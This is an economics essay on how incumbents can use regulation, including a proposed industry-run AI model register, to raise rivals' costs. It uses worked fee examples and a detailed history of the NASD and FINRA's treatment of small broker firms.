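An incumbent profits from a cost-raising rule as soon as it takes effect, even if its rivals stay in the market, because rivals with higher costs sell less and charge more. The incumbent doesn't need large reserves. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Competitors have good reason to believe that the incumbent will stick with the strategy, because it loses no money by doing so. A rule is also harder to reverse than a price.

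Economists have since found conditions in which predatory pricing makes sense. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) cites work showing that a victim may be unable to borrow enough to survive a price war, because lenders can't tell whether it is a good company. Lenders have this problem with many startups. Predatory pricing also works well alongside raising rivals' costs. Standard Oil allegedly charged rivals more to use its pipelines while it was cutting the price of refined products.

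### When everyone pays the same fee

Unlike miners' wages, registration is mostly a fixed cost, because a developer pays for a model's form, tests and audit once, however many customers it has. A fixed charge on an established rival doesn't change what it costs to serve one more customer, so the market price stays the same unless a firm leaves. But Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) note in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* that a fixed charge discourages potential entrants just as a charge on every unit would, because they look at average cost when deciding whether to enter.

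*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a fixed charge can also drive out companies already in the market. This result is stronger than the older one because the strategy can be profitable even if it raises the costs of the company using it by as much as its rivals' costs, or by more.

A company's profit rises faster and faster as the number of competitors falls, because each remaining company gets a larger share of the market and weaker competition makes the whole market more profitable. In one standard model, where companies choose how much to produce, profits before fixed costs might be 144 each with four companies, 225 with three, 400 with two and 900 for a monopolist. If fixed costs are 150, three companies can survive and earn 75 each, but a fourth would lose money. If one of the three can push everyone's fixed costs up to 225, they all make no profit and one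 leaves. The other two then earn 175 each, 100 more than before, even though their fixed costs are 75 higher. A company able to push fixed costs up to 400 could have the market to itself and earn 500.

Raising costs to drive out a rival works only if the company that raises them isn't the one that leaves. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals can infer it will stay, because a company that planned to leave would have done better not to raise costs. In practice, the company with less cash probably leaves. It may not be the less efficient one, since in Hviid and Olczak's model a company can drive out a rival with somewhat lower production costs.

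In one model, established companies may want to "gold-plate" regulation, adding requirements that officials didn't ask for, and may have little interest in removing red tape. Governments tend to assume that a company arguing for a costlier rule is public-spirited. The model gives officials a reason to check how the rule would affect the number of competitors before accepting that explanation.

This example uses illustrative figures, not estimates of actual AI registration costs. A startup expects a new model to earn $12 million after the cost of running it for customers, and has to spend $9 million on training and launch. Without registration, the startup would make a $3 million profit. If registration costs $2 million, it would still make $1 million, so it enters the market. If registration costs $4 million, it would lose $1 million, so it stays out.

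A developer with a training budget of $500 million pays the same $4 million, or 0.8 percent of its budget. That amount adds 44 percent to the startup's $9 million. The large developer could register five models a year for 4 percent of its budget.

A delay in approval works like a fee. Suppose the startup spends $500,000 a month on staff and rented computers while it waits, and its model will earn the $12 million evenly over a year before better models replace it. Each month of waiting then costs it $1 million in lost sales and $500,000 for staff and computers, or $1.5 million in total. Two months of review would use up the whole $3 million profit, even if registration were free. A company with other models on sale would lose only the extra profit from the new one.

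The risk of refusal can also keep startups out. If registration costs $2 million but one startup in ten is refused after it has trained its model, the expected margin falls to $10.8 million while the costs stay at $11 million. Even a founder who cared only about the average outcome would stay out. The register would have no record of such founders, because they would never have applied.

Subsidies also change this calculation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that heavy compliance costs can entrench large laboratories. It proposes lighter requirements for less capable models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) for startups, free compliance software, and grants for academic and nonprofit developers. If free software and a grant were together worth $1.5 million to the startup facing the $4 million charge, it would make $500,000 and enter.

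### What changes when incumbents run the register

In most of this theory, incumbents need a government to adopt the rule. Salop and colleagues describe a kind of auction, in which the companies that want a rule have to outspend those it would hurt on lobbying, lawyers and reports. They add that potential entrants are a "better buy" because they are cheaper to exclude than established companies. An established company has already paid for its plant, so it has more to lose and will fight harder. Many potential entrants don't exist yet, so they can't hire lobbyists to oppose the rule.

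With an industry-run body, the incumbents can skip the auction. Salop and Scheffman's simplest model assumes that the dominant firm sets the rule directly, which is unrealistic for a statute but not far from the reported plan for SAFA. Its three founders compete, and each would presumably object to a rule that favored the other two, but those objections would do little to protect companies outside the body.

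Whoever writes the criteria can choose ones they already meet. In the first worked example, a rule that described the incumbent's existing procedures would add nothing to its costs, and its profit would rise to 1,375. The founders could write such a rule without bad intentions, since people naturally regard their own procedures as sensible. The European Union's AI Act, which leaves much of the detail to standards bodies, has raised similar worries. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes those bodies as influenced by vendors and cites older work showing that outside auditors can be captured as well.

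Control over timing is nearly as useful to the founders. It would give them a head start on each new standard and let them exempt models already on sale. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *An Introduction to the Effect of Regulation on Employment and Wages* notes that entry rules often apply only to new firms, because established ones are exempt or have already paid. The order of review also matters, because with delay costing $1.5 million a month, a startup at the back of the queue could lose its profit even if its application is never rejected.

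Registration would also require rivals to disclose confidential information, such as the scale of a training run, test results and the planned release date. If a founder's staff learned that a startup would release a cheap coding model in March, the founder could cut its own price in February. If the startup lost $2 million of margin as a result, the effect on it would be the same as a $2 million fee. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes a related danger, that government regulators could use safety reporting to monitor laboratories' capabilities. Competitors would have a more direct commercial use for the same reports.

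Finally, a registration body could apply the same rules more strictly to outsiders than to its members, because terms such as "appropriate" testing or a "materially new" model leave room for judgment. Something similar happened with airline reservation systems. American Airlines and United Airlines owned two of the computer systems that displayed flight schedules, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, found that the displays favored the airlines that owned the systems. Krattenmaker and Salop's *Exclusion and Antitrust* recounts that other airlines could still appear in the listings, but attracting passengers cost them more and they lost market share. Neither owner had to dominate air travel, a fairly unconcentrated market, to gain this advantage.

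### Evidence from factories, drugs and oil

The theory is much better developed than the evidence for it. In 1984, Salop and colleagues found little decisive proof that companies' pursuit of profit was the only explanation for a regulation. A real safety problem can usually explain the same rule.

*Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1987) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect. It examines how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency affected wages and profits. Hviid and Olczak cite the study as showing that companies had used both agencies' rules to hurt competitors by raising their costs. This directly supports the idea that general safety rules can shift profits between companies. But profits alone can't show why a rule was adopted, since a company may gain from a rule it never asked for. Factories also differ from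 AI developers, whose compliance costs depend less on buildings and machinery. Auditing after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer comparison, because the law required audit firms to register.

Lobbying is clearer evidence of motive. Hviid and Olczak describe the economist Sharon Oster's 1982 work on brand-name drug makers that lobbied in the 1970s for rules that would disadvantage generic drug makers. They also discuss the North American Free Trade Agreement, under which companies had to complete a costly application to get a lower tariff. A company that couldn't survive paying the full tariff could be ruined if its rivals succeeded in making the application more expensive. Much like a registration fee, the application was a fixed cost of reaching a market.

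The American government has also tried to prove cases of this general kind, mostly without success. Around 1980 the Federal Trade Commission asked Scheffman, then a staff economist, to find a theory to support its case against the oil industry. The commission alleged that the eight largest companies, with about half the market, were overpaying for crude oil to squeeze independent gasoline sellers. Scheffman found a theory under which this could work, but he also found that the independents were growing and gaining market share, partly because the large companies were selling them more gasoline. Company documents were full of worries about the independents, but the squeeze hadn't happened.

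Majure and Sfekas (2025), in *Is There a Better Approach to Vertical Merger Analysis?*, report that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department have lost a series of cases over mergers between companies and their suppliers or distributors. They suggest this is partly because the government relied too heavily on technical models of raising rivals' costs. These cases weren't about regulation, so they don't count much against the theory that registration can raise rivals' costs. But they do suggest that a startup would struggle to prove in court that an industry body had deliberately raised its costs.

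Hviid and Olczak describe a 2004 study by Durham and colleagues in which sellers in a laboratory market tried to signal to one another to keep prices up when fixed costs were large. A costly register might therefore also harm buyers by weakening competition among large AI developers, even if no developer left the market.

### Exclusion or efficiency

Many lawyers and economists, especially those associated with the University of Chicago, thought that courts had become too ready to call ordinary competition exclusion. A company that builds a better product also raises its rivals' costs, because they have to catch up. Liebeler made a similar argument in *Exclusion and Efficiency*, his 1987 reply to Krattenmaker and Salop. He wrote that property rights raise rivals' costs too, so the question was which rivals' costs the law should raise. Ford can't use a General Motors factory without paying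 for permission, and nobody thinks that General Motors should have to let it in. He said the same of the airline reservation systems, which American and United had paid to build. In his view, airlines that wanted equal treatment without contributing were asking for a free ride.

This objection is strong for an AI register. If the founders spend years and a great deal of computing power on tests for dangerous abilities, it seems fair to charge other developers who use the tests. More importantly, the tests might prevent serious harm. In the first worked example, the rule cost society 222.50 per period after counting the incumbent's gain. If it prevented accident losses of more than that per period, it would be a good rule even though the incumbent profited. Salop and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can benefit consumers and still enrich a group of producers.

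Krattenmaker and Salop reply that courts can often remove the part of an arrangement that excludes rivals and keep the part that saves money. In their example, Alcoa allegedly paid electric utilities in 1914 not to supply rival aluminum makers, though it wasn't buying the electricity itself. Such a contract served no purpose except exclusion. Most arrangements both exclude rivals and save money, and in those cases the court can strike out just the clause that excludes.

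A register's rules can be judged the same way. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has a safety benefit, whichever company developed it. Keeping the passing standard secret from nonmembers, or reviewing members' models first, has very little safety benefit, so the efficiency argument wouldn't justify either provision. A requirement to have a large in-house security team is harder to judge, because it might make a model safer but would certainly be easier for Google to afford than for a smaller developer.

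Liebeler's side was also right that a rise in rivals' costs proves little by itself. In Salop and Scheffman's own model, a cost-raising strategy can lower the market price or even raise the victims' profits. Scheffman later wrote that the model offers no guidance on how to tell such a strategy from vigorous competition. To show that a particular register is exclusionary, one therefore has to examine its rules and what happens to entrants.

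### Who would pay to keep entrants out

Incumbents who want a costly rule would each prefer that the others pay to set it up. If three companies pay for a register that keeps newcomers out, every other large company benefits without contributing.

Suppose an industry register costs $60 million a year to run, and keeping entrants out is worth $30 million a year to each of five large developers. The five together would gain $150 million, but no single developer would pay $60 million to gain $30 million. If three split the bill, each would pay $20 million and come out $10 million ahead, while the other two would get their $30 million free. If one of the three dropped out, the remaining two would pay $30 million each and only break even, so the register would probably close. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay, though not a strong one.

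Salop and colleagues expect free-riding to make companies spend less on a rule than it is worth to them. Three developers are therefore less likely to build an expensive body purely to exclude startups, which are a small threat to any one of them. But if the founders would pay for the body anyway for other reasons, such as reducing sudden government orders or protecting themselves from accidents at another laboratory, excluding startups would cost them nothing extra. Membership fees could also spread the cost, possibly to the startups themselves.

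### When a certificate helps an unknown company

Besides adding costs, registration may bring in customers. A hospital considering an unfamiliar startup can't easily tell whether the startup's model is safe, and it may buy from Google instead because a mistake would be easier to defend. A trustworthy certificate would help the startup more than it would help Google.

Buyers have a financial reason to care about safety. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. The economic model doesn't include new entrants, so it supports only the claim that buyers will pay more for safety. Whether a certificate would help buyers trust a small developer depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones.

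The older theory also has this gap, since Salop and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that a costly rule improves the product and so increases demand for it. If registration did increase demand, the startup in the second example might well enter even at the higher charge. It loses $1 million if registration costs $4 million, but it would make $1.5 million if the certificate won it enough customers to raise its margin from $12 million to $14.5 million.

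But a voluntary certificate would give a startup the same benefit. A startup that expected to gain $2.5 million would buy the certificate for anything less than that, and one that sold to hobbyists who didn't care could do without it. Compulsory registration would add only the developers for whom the certificate isn't worth its price, and some of them would leave the market. Compulsion therefore has to be justified by harm to people other than the buyer, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model. That is a good reason to require tests of a model that could do such harm, but not of a small developer's model that couldn't.

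## Stockbrokers: the NASD and FINRA

Almost any American firm that wants to trade securities for the public has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that can reject its application. FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), have admitted and policed brokers since 1939, so the AI bodies modelled on FINRA have a long record to learn from. In the early 1990s established dealers used the NASD against a group of small competitors, and the SEC, the federal agency that was supposed to supervise the NASD, took years to stop them.

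### How brokers came to regulate themselves

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 set up the SEC and relied on the stock exchanges to police their own members. Dealers who traded over the counter (by telephone rather than on an exchange floor) had no comparable body. Congress provided for one in the Maloney Act of 1938, and the dealers organized the NASD the following year. The SEC's August 1996 report on the NASD set out the usual case for this arrangement, which is that people in the industry understand its complexities and can respond quickly, and that the government needs fewer staff. The law barred the NASD from fixing minimum profits or discriminating unfairly between dealers, and required it to follow a fair procedure when it denied anyone access.

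Membership was voluntary at first, but the Maloney Act allowed the NASD to bar its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers normally gave each other. A dealer outside the association therefore bought at the same price as the public and had little margin when it resold. This was the main pressure to join for more than forty years, until Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms in 1983.

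Until 1975, if a self-regulatory body such as the NASD neglected its duties, the SEC could generally only end the body's registration or write rules of its own, so it rarely acted. One exception was its 1966 move to close the San Francisco Mining Exchange. The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 required self-regulatory bodies to submit their rule changes to the SEC and gave it milder, more usable penalties, such as formal censure. Even so, by the SEC's own count, it had brought only four such enforcement actions before its 1996 case against the NASD.

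By then the NASD also owned a stock market, Nasdaq, which it had founded in 1971. By the mid-1990s Nasdaq was the second-largest stock market in the United States, with nearly 6,000 stocks. The NASD was supposed to both attract business to Nasdaq and discipline the dealers Nasdaq depended on.

### The missing odd eighths

Nasdaq worked through market makers, dealers who stood ready to buy a stock at one displayed price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They earned the difference, called the spread. Most stocks were then priced in eighths of a dollar, so their narrowest possible spread was 12.5 cents.

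Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers almost never quoted 70 of them, including Apple, in odd eighths (one, three, five or seven eighths of a dollar). Without odd eighths, every quote is a multiple of 25 cents, so the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250, compared with $125 if the spread were an eighth of a dollar. They tested ordinary explanations, such as trading volume, but none accounted for the pattern. Their result raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

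Publicity about the study set off investigations by the SEC and the Justice Department, according to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003). The SEC had also heard complaints since 1993 that dealers were using the NASD's rules to hamper competitors. Its staff listened to thousands of hours of taped telephone calls and found that, by convention, a dealer whose own spread on a stock was 75 cents or more quoted it only in quarters of a dollar. Quotes for more than 90 percent of the roughly 1,900 domestic stocks priced above $10 followed the convention. Dealers who broke it received angry calls, and some colleagues refused to trade with them.

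Paul Godek argued in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* that "preference trading" could explain the pattern without collusion. Brokers often sent their orders to a favored dealer who promised to match the best displayed price, so a dealer who improved its quote won few extra orders. This would weaken the incentive to cut prices even if the dealers had no agreement, and the Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all of them. The harassing calls are harder to explain this way, since nobody needs to threaten a competitor who has no reason to cut its price. The dealers also used odd eighths freely on Instinet, a private trading system whose quotes the public couldn't see.

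The NASD had known since 1990 about the convention and about pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. In June 1992 a senior official wrote a memo recommending that the NASD protect these dealers from harassment. The memo went to top management, which did nothing about the harassment. After Christie and Schultz's study came out, the NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit the study. One agreement with an outside economist let the NASD stop publication by paying $1,000.

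### The small-order firms

The price convention hurt customers and any dealer that wanted to compete on price. The NASD's treatment of firms that used its Small Order Execution System (SOES) is more relevant to exclusion. SOES filled orders of up to 1,000 shares at the best displayed price without asking the dealer. Many dealers had withdrawn from it during the crash of October 1987, so in June 1988 the NASD made it compulsory for all Nasdaq market makers.

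Some brokers then built a business on the system's speed. Suppose good news comes out about a stock that ten dealers are offering at $20.25. Nine raise their quotes at once, but the tenth is slow. A customer of a SOES firm buys 1,000 shares from the slow dealer at $20.25, sells them moments later to another dealer at $20.50, and makes $250.

Dealers called these firms "SOES bandits" and complained that professionals were abusing a system meant for small investors, and that the losses forced dealers to widen their spreads. The SOES firms replied that dealers often refused to honor their quotes over the telephone, so automatic execution was the only reliable way to trade. Both sides had a point, and a neutral body might well have put some limits on SOES trading.

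The NASD wasn't neutral. According to the appendix to the SEC's report (1996), 39 of the 49 people who served on the committee that shaped trading rules between 1987 and 1994 came from market-making firms. On the committee that dealt with suspected violations, 36 of 39 did. Neither committee had a member from a firm generally regarded as a SOES firm. About half of the 61 officers and directors of two dealers' trade associations also held significant positions at the NASD, usually at the same time.

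Four sets of rule changes followed, all in the dealers' favor. In July 1988 a dealers' association wrote to the NASD's president asking it to combine certain orders when applying the size limit, and less than a month later the NASD issued an interpretation that did so. That December it barred customers from SOES if they traded in and out of stocks too often. In 1991 it widened that ban and gave dealers a delay between automatic trades. It told the SEC that the delay would last fifteen seconds but set it at twenty, and the SEC discovered the difference only during its investigation. In January 1994 it gave dealers time to update their quotes after trading 1,000 shares on SOES, down from 5,000.

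The SEC approved the changes. It generally deferred to the NASD's expertise, as it is meant to, and accepted the NASD's predictions about the harm SOES firms caused. William Timpinaro, a customer whose account the NASD had classified as professional, then went to court with his co-owner, Geraldine. In *Timpinaro v. SEC* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington criticized the vague definition of a professional account and thought the SEC should have found out whether trading data could settle the question. The NASD's trading committee had deliberately avoided defining excessive trading numerically, preferring to use its own judgment to identify it.

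After that the SEC asked for data and allowed the 1994 changes only as a one-year trial. The NASD reported to the SEC that the changes had narrowed spreads, but a senior NASD executive had told dealers at a private meeting in May 1994 that spreads had not narrowed. The SEC refused to make the trial permanent and restored the 1,000-share order size in March 1995, though it kept some of the other restrictions.

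Enforcement was lopsided too. The NASD set up a telephone line for complaints about SOES and ran four rounds of coordinated inspections of SOES firms between 1991 and 1994. It timed the first for the start of the Gulf War, when it expected the market to fall, and that round found no breach of the SOES rules. When staff brought an emergency case against one firm, an executive congratulated them on the service they had given "our market maker customers." The NASD never ran a comparable round to check whether dealers honored their quotes or reported their trades on time, although both failings were widespread. The SEC said it wasn't judging individual cases, and some SOES firms may well have broken the rules.

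### How New York handled applications

About three-quarters of the SOES firms were in the NASD's New York district, and local committees made up largely of market makers decided which firms could join. In May 1993 the district gave a new subcommittee the final say on applications, partly to provide "enhanced review" of newcomers.

That autumn a staff member drafted a page of guidelines for refusing applicants. One guideline would have denied membership to a firm whose owners had recently worked for a "known SOES activist" and wanted to do the same kind of trading. An NASD lawyer advised that the rules didn't allow this, so the district's director did not adopt the guidelines. But the supervisor who processed applications received a copy of them without the lawyer's advice and used it to pick out issues for the subcommittee.

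Staff also kept a list of applicants of "regulatory concern," and sometimes listed a firm partly because the subcommittee believed it would use SOES. Some of these firms waited a long time, and at least one gave up. Others got in only after accepting conditions. The NASD barred some from using SOES, limited how many SOES terminals others could have, and required some to count orders placed within seven minutes as one order, when the rule for everyone else was five minutes. It wrote its ban on frequent trading into membership agreements, so that a firm could lose its membership for violating it, and left the ban in some agreements for up to eighteen months after repealing the rule. It also made new members promise not to ask for changes to their agreements for six months to a year, though its rules allowed them to ask at any time.

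This is good evidence that incumbents who control admissions can use them against a rival business model. The SEC's evidence is weaker on how much entry they prevented. The SEC gave no total for the firms delayed, and it noted that expected SOES use was usually not the only reason for listing an applicant. It also declined to say whether any particular decision was wrong. Most of the harm it documented came through delay and conditions, which are difficult to appeal. An applicant that the NASD refused could go to the district committee, then a national committee, then the board and finally the SEC, but an applicant still waiting had no decision to challenge. A firm that accepted conditions could open for business, and probably did not want to fight its new regulator.

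### Reforms

The NASD started to reorganize before the SEC finished its investigation. In November 1994 it asked a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to review its structure. In September 1995 the committee recommended separating the regulator from the stock market and giving the public at least half the seats on their boards. Until April 1996, the NASD's by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on its board.

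On August 8, 1996 the SEC censured the NASD. In the settlement, announced the same day the report came out (SEC 1996), the NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings. It promised to spend another $100 million over five years, mostly on surveillance and enforcement staff. It also agreed to bring in legally trained hearing officers, protect its staff from members' commercial interests and apply uniform criteria to applicants. The SEC thought that staff alone, not the local committees, should decide on applications. In its reply, the NASD (1996) called itself "a very different, and stronger, organization" than it had been a year earlier.

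In May 1997, the SEC (1997) published proposed rules that gave applicants more detailed and objective standards and put time limits on the NASD's decisions. Starting that January, the SEC also phased in rules that brought the better prices dealers offered on systems like Instinet into the public quotes, which made secret discounts harder to maintain.

NASD members voted in April 2000 to sell part of Nasdaq to outside investors (SEC, *The Nasdaq Stock Market, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Application for Registration*, 2001). In July 2007 the NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's supervision of member firms and became FINRA (SEC notice, 2008).

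These reforms corrected the specific abuses that the SEC had found, but they came slowly. The first rule against SOES firms dates from August 1988, the court's criticism from 1993 and the settlement from 1996. A small firm that started in 1988 would have had to survive eight years of hostile regulation to benefit. The SEC acted only after an academic study and a private lawsuit had embarrassed those involved.

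### Joining FINRA now

Under FINRA's by-laws, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with the seats divided by firm size. Small firms, which have up to 150 registered representatives (the people licensed to deal with the public, here called brokers), elect three. Firms with 151 to 499 brokers elect one, and larger firms elect three. Small firms made up 89 percent of members in 2025 and employed about 9 percent of brokers, according to FINRA's yearly industry snapshot (2026). They therefore elect far fewer of the seven governors than they would if seats were allotted by number of firms, but far more than if seats were allotted by number of brokers.

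To join, a firm sends FINRA a business plan and details of its owners, finances and supervisory procedures. FINRA's staff ask for whatever is missing, interview the applicant, and then approve the application, approve it with restrictions or refuse it. Under FINRA's Rule 1014 they have 180 days to decide, unless the applicant agrees to a later date. If they miss the deadline, the applicant can ask the board to order a decision, and the board can give the staff at most 90 more days. This right to go to the board is probably the most useful protection from the 1990s, because it gives applicants a way to challenge delay.

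Six months is still a long time for a new business. A founder who pays four people $10,000 a month each during the wait would spend $240,000, while the application fee for a firm of that size is $7,500.

### What membership costs

The application fee rises with the number of brokers. FINRA's *Section 4 Fees* sets it at $7,500 for up to 10 brokers, $12,500 for 11 to 100, $20,000 for 101 to 150, and $55,000 for more than 5,000, the largest category. A firm that will hold customers' money and securities pays another $5,000. Small firms pay less in total but much more per broker. A firm with ten brokers pays $750 for each, and a firm with 5,500 pays $10.

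Most of FINRA's income comes from three charges, on a member's revenue, trading and staff, which a notice published by the SEC (2024) describes. The annual bills estimated below use the 2026 rates from FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* and leave out the trading charge and several minor fees. The three firms are invented. The small one has 12 brokers, the median for FINRA members, and the revenues are round numbers.

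| | Small firm | Mid-size firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers | 12 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Offices | 1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Revenue | $3 million | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Charge on revenue | $4,854 | $142,773 | $2,871,823 |
| Charge on staff | $2,870 | $45,300 | $2,250,300 |
| Office fees | $320 | $6,400 | $491,250 |
| Total | $8,044 | $194,473 | $5,613,373 |
| Share of revenue | 0.27% | 0.39% | 0.11% |

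As a share of revenue, the small firm pays about two and a half times what the large firm pays. The mid-size firm pays the largest share, because FINRA's highest rate for firms of these sizes, 0.39 percent, applies to revenue between $25 million and $50 million. A flat annual fee would be much harder on small firms. If the three firms split their $5.8 million total equally, each would owe about $1.9 million, or nearly two-thirds of the small firm's revenue.

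FINRA's fees will rise in steps from 2026 to 2029 under a plan that the SEC approved in January 2025. The small firm's bill would go from $7,364 in 2025 to $9,580 in 2029, an increase of 30 percent, and the large firm's would rise by 37 percent. The extra $2,216 would be unlikely to make a firm of 12 close.

Complying with the rules almost certainly costs small firms more than the fees do. If the small firm hired one compliance officer for $150,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the salary would equal 5 percent of its revenue and about 19 times what it pays FINRA. Many small firms avoid this by giving the job to an owner or an outside consultant. The large firm needs a compliance department, but it can spread the cost over $5 billion in revenue.

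Small firms also complain about enforcement. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that their executives have said privately for years that FINRA picks on firms without the resources to fight back. The complaint resembles those made in the 1990s. Testing it would require comparing how often FINRA punishes small and large firms for similar violations. A count of cases against small firms wouldn't be enough, since nearly nine in ten members are small.

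### Appeals and the Alpine case

An applicant that FINRA's staff refuse, or admit on terms it can't accept, has several places to go:

1. It has 25 days to appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's appeal body, whose members come from inside and outside the industry. The council can hold a hearing and can uphold, change or reverse the staff's decision. FINRA's board may choose to review the result.
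2. It then has 30 days to take the case to the SEC, which checks whether the grounds for refusal are true and whether FINRA followed its own rules. The SEC must also overturn a refusal that burdens competition more than the purposes of the securities laws justify.
3. If it loses there, it has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, which generally accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

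The competition test in the second step matters most to a newcomer, because it lets the firm argue about how a refusal would affect competition as well as about the paperwork. The procedure's weakness is that the applicant cannot work as a broker until it wins, so it has to pay its lawyers without any brokerage revenue.

Firms that are already members are now better protected against expulsion. In 2022 FINRA sanctioned a broker, Alpine Securities, for breaking its rules, and later started a fast-track proceeding that could have ended in expulsion. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional. On November 22, 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or the time for requesting a review had run out. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) notes that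 the three judges agreed on this order but split two to one on FINRA's wider authority.

The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which requires a government body to supervise any private body that the law gives regulatory powers (National Law Review, *Alpine v. FINRA Big News*, 2024). It thought Alpine would probably win its argument that expulsion without prior government review violated the doctrine. It also found that Alpine would suffer harm that no later ruling could repair. According to A&O Shearman's *DC Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction* (2024), expulsion would put the firm out of business long before the SEC could review the case.

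The order was a narrow preliminary injunction that left Alpine's main constitutional challenges undecided, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) emphasizes. According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, the fast-track proceeding could continue. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined in June 2025.

Alpine was a member facing expulsion, and the order doesn't help a firm that FINRA won't admit. An established broker can now keep trading while the SEC reviews its expulsion, at least on this court's reasoning, but a newcomer can't trade while it appeals a refusal.

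### Why there are fewer firms

FINRA had 4,455 member firms at the end of 2011 and 3,184 at the end of 2025, a fall of 29 percent. From 2011 through 2025, 3,206 firms left and 1,813 joined, with more leaving than joining every year. FINRA still admits new firms, and between 96 and 172 joined each year, about 3 or 4 percent of the total.

The FINRA figures by size cover 2021 to 2025:

| Brokers in the firm | Firms in 2021 | Firms in 2025 | Change |
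|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 1,595 | 1,495 | −6% |
| 11 to 20 | 589 | 492 | −16% |
| 21 to 150 | 864 | 845 | −2% |
| 151 to 499 | 185 | 197 | +6% |
| 500 or more | 161 | 155 | −4% |
| All firms | 3,394 | 3,184 | −6% |

FINRA attributes the concentration to competition, the advantages of scale in technology, regulatory costs and succession planning. It doesn't say how much each contributes, but the figures allow some rough tests.

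FINRA kept its fee rates the same in 2025, but the number of firms still fell by 65. Fees are about a quarter of one percent of a small firm's revenue, so they are very unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

If fixed compliance costs were driving firms out, we would expect the smallest to disappear fastest. But the number of firms with ten brokers or fewer fell at the same rate as the whole industry, and the steep fall was among firms with 11 to 20. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it is not decisive, because a firm that shrinks from 12 brokers to 9 moves into the smallest group and hides some of that group's losses. The smallest firms may also do simple kinds of business that are subject to fewer rules.

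Electronic trading and narrower spreads took away much of the income that dealers earned on each trade, so one would expect fewer, larger dealers. But much of that change came before 2011, and it can't easily explain why small firms that never made markets were still closing in the 2020s, though the rising cost of technology might.

**Mergers and retirements.** The number of brokers rose by 2 percent between 2011 and 2025 while the number of firms fell by more than a quarter, so most of the work evidently moved to larger firms. The figures don't distinguish firms that were sold from firms that closed and whose brokers found new jobs. FINRA's fees don't particularly encourage small firms to merge, since its *Schedule of Registration and Exam Fees* sets the same $7,500 for reviewing a merger by a firm of up to ten brokers as for a new application. Retirement probably plays a part. The median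 member firm had been in business for 15.4 years in 2015 and 20.2 years in 2025. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* cites this as a sign that established firms increasingly dominate the industry.

**Moves to investment advice.** Investment advisers charge clients for advice, usually a percentage of the money they manage, and don't have to join FINRA. Between 2016 and 2025 the number of firms registered only as brokers fell by 13 percent, while the number registered as both brokers and advisers fell by 39 percent, from 609 to 373. This would fit firms with both licenses giving up the broker's license and keeping the adviser's. Over the same period the number of firms registered only as advisers grew by 3,183, to 32,263. Most of the added firms can't be former brokers, because FINRA's membership shrank by only 651.

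Mergers and the shift to advice are therefore the best-supported explanations, and FINRA's fees are the least supported. The ordinary cost of compliance is also plausible, partly because it may be one reason brokers become advisers. None of these counts includes people who looked at the requirements and never applied.

### The advisers who stayed outside

FINRA once came close to supervising investment advisers too. After the financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to study how well it was examining them. In January 2011 the SEC's staff reported that the agency was examining only about 9 percent of registered advisers a year. The staff suggested three remedies: charging advisers fees to pay for more SEC examiners, requiring advisers to join one or more self-regulatory organizations, or letting FINRA examine firms that were both brokers and advisers. In April 2012 Spencer Bachus, the Republican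 chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, and Carolyn McCarthy, a Democrat, introduced a bill for the second option, and FINRA wanted to be the organization that supervised advisers.

Advisers' groups fought the bill, and the two sides produced very different estimates of its cost. A Boston Consulting Group study paid for by opponents put the annual cost of using FINRA at $550 million to $610 million, including the SEC's cost of supervising it, and the cost of expanding the SEC's own examinations at $240 million to $270 million. FINRA estimated that it could do the work for $150 million to $155 million a year, after spending $12 million to $15 million to set up.

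Both estimates came from parties with a stake in the outcome, and they differed by a factor of almost four. Spread evenly over 10,000 advisers, the consultants' figure comes to between $55,000 and $61,000 a firm and FINRA's to about $15,000. An adviser with revenue of $500,000 would pay more than a tenth of it under the consultants' estimate and 3 percent under FINRA's. Actual fees would have depended on size, as they do for brokers, but small advisers could not know which estimate to plan for.

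Bachus shelved the bill that summer. A Democratic alternative from Maxine Waters would have funded more SEC examinations through fees on advisers, but it didn't pass either. Advisers therefore still answer directly to the SEC or to state regulators.

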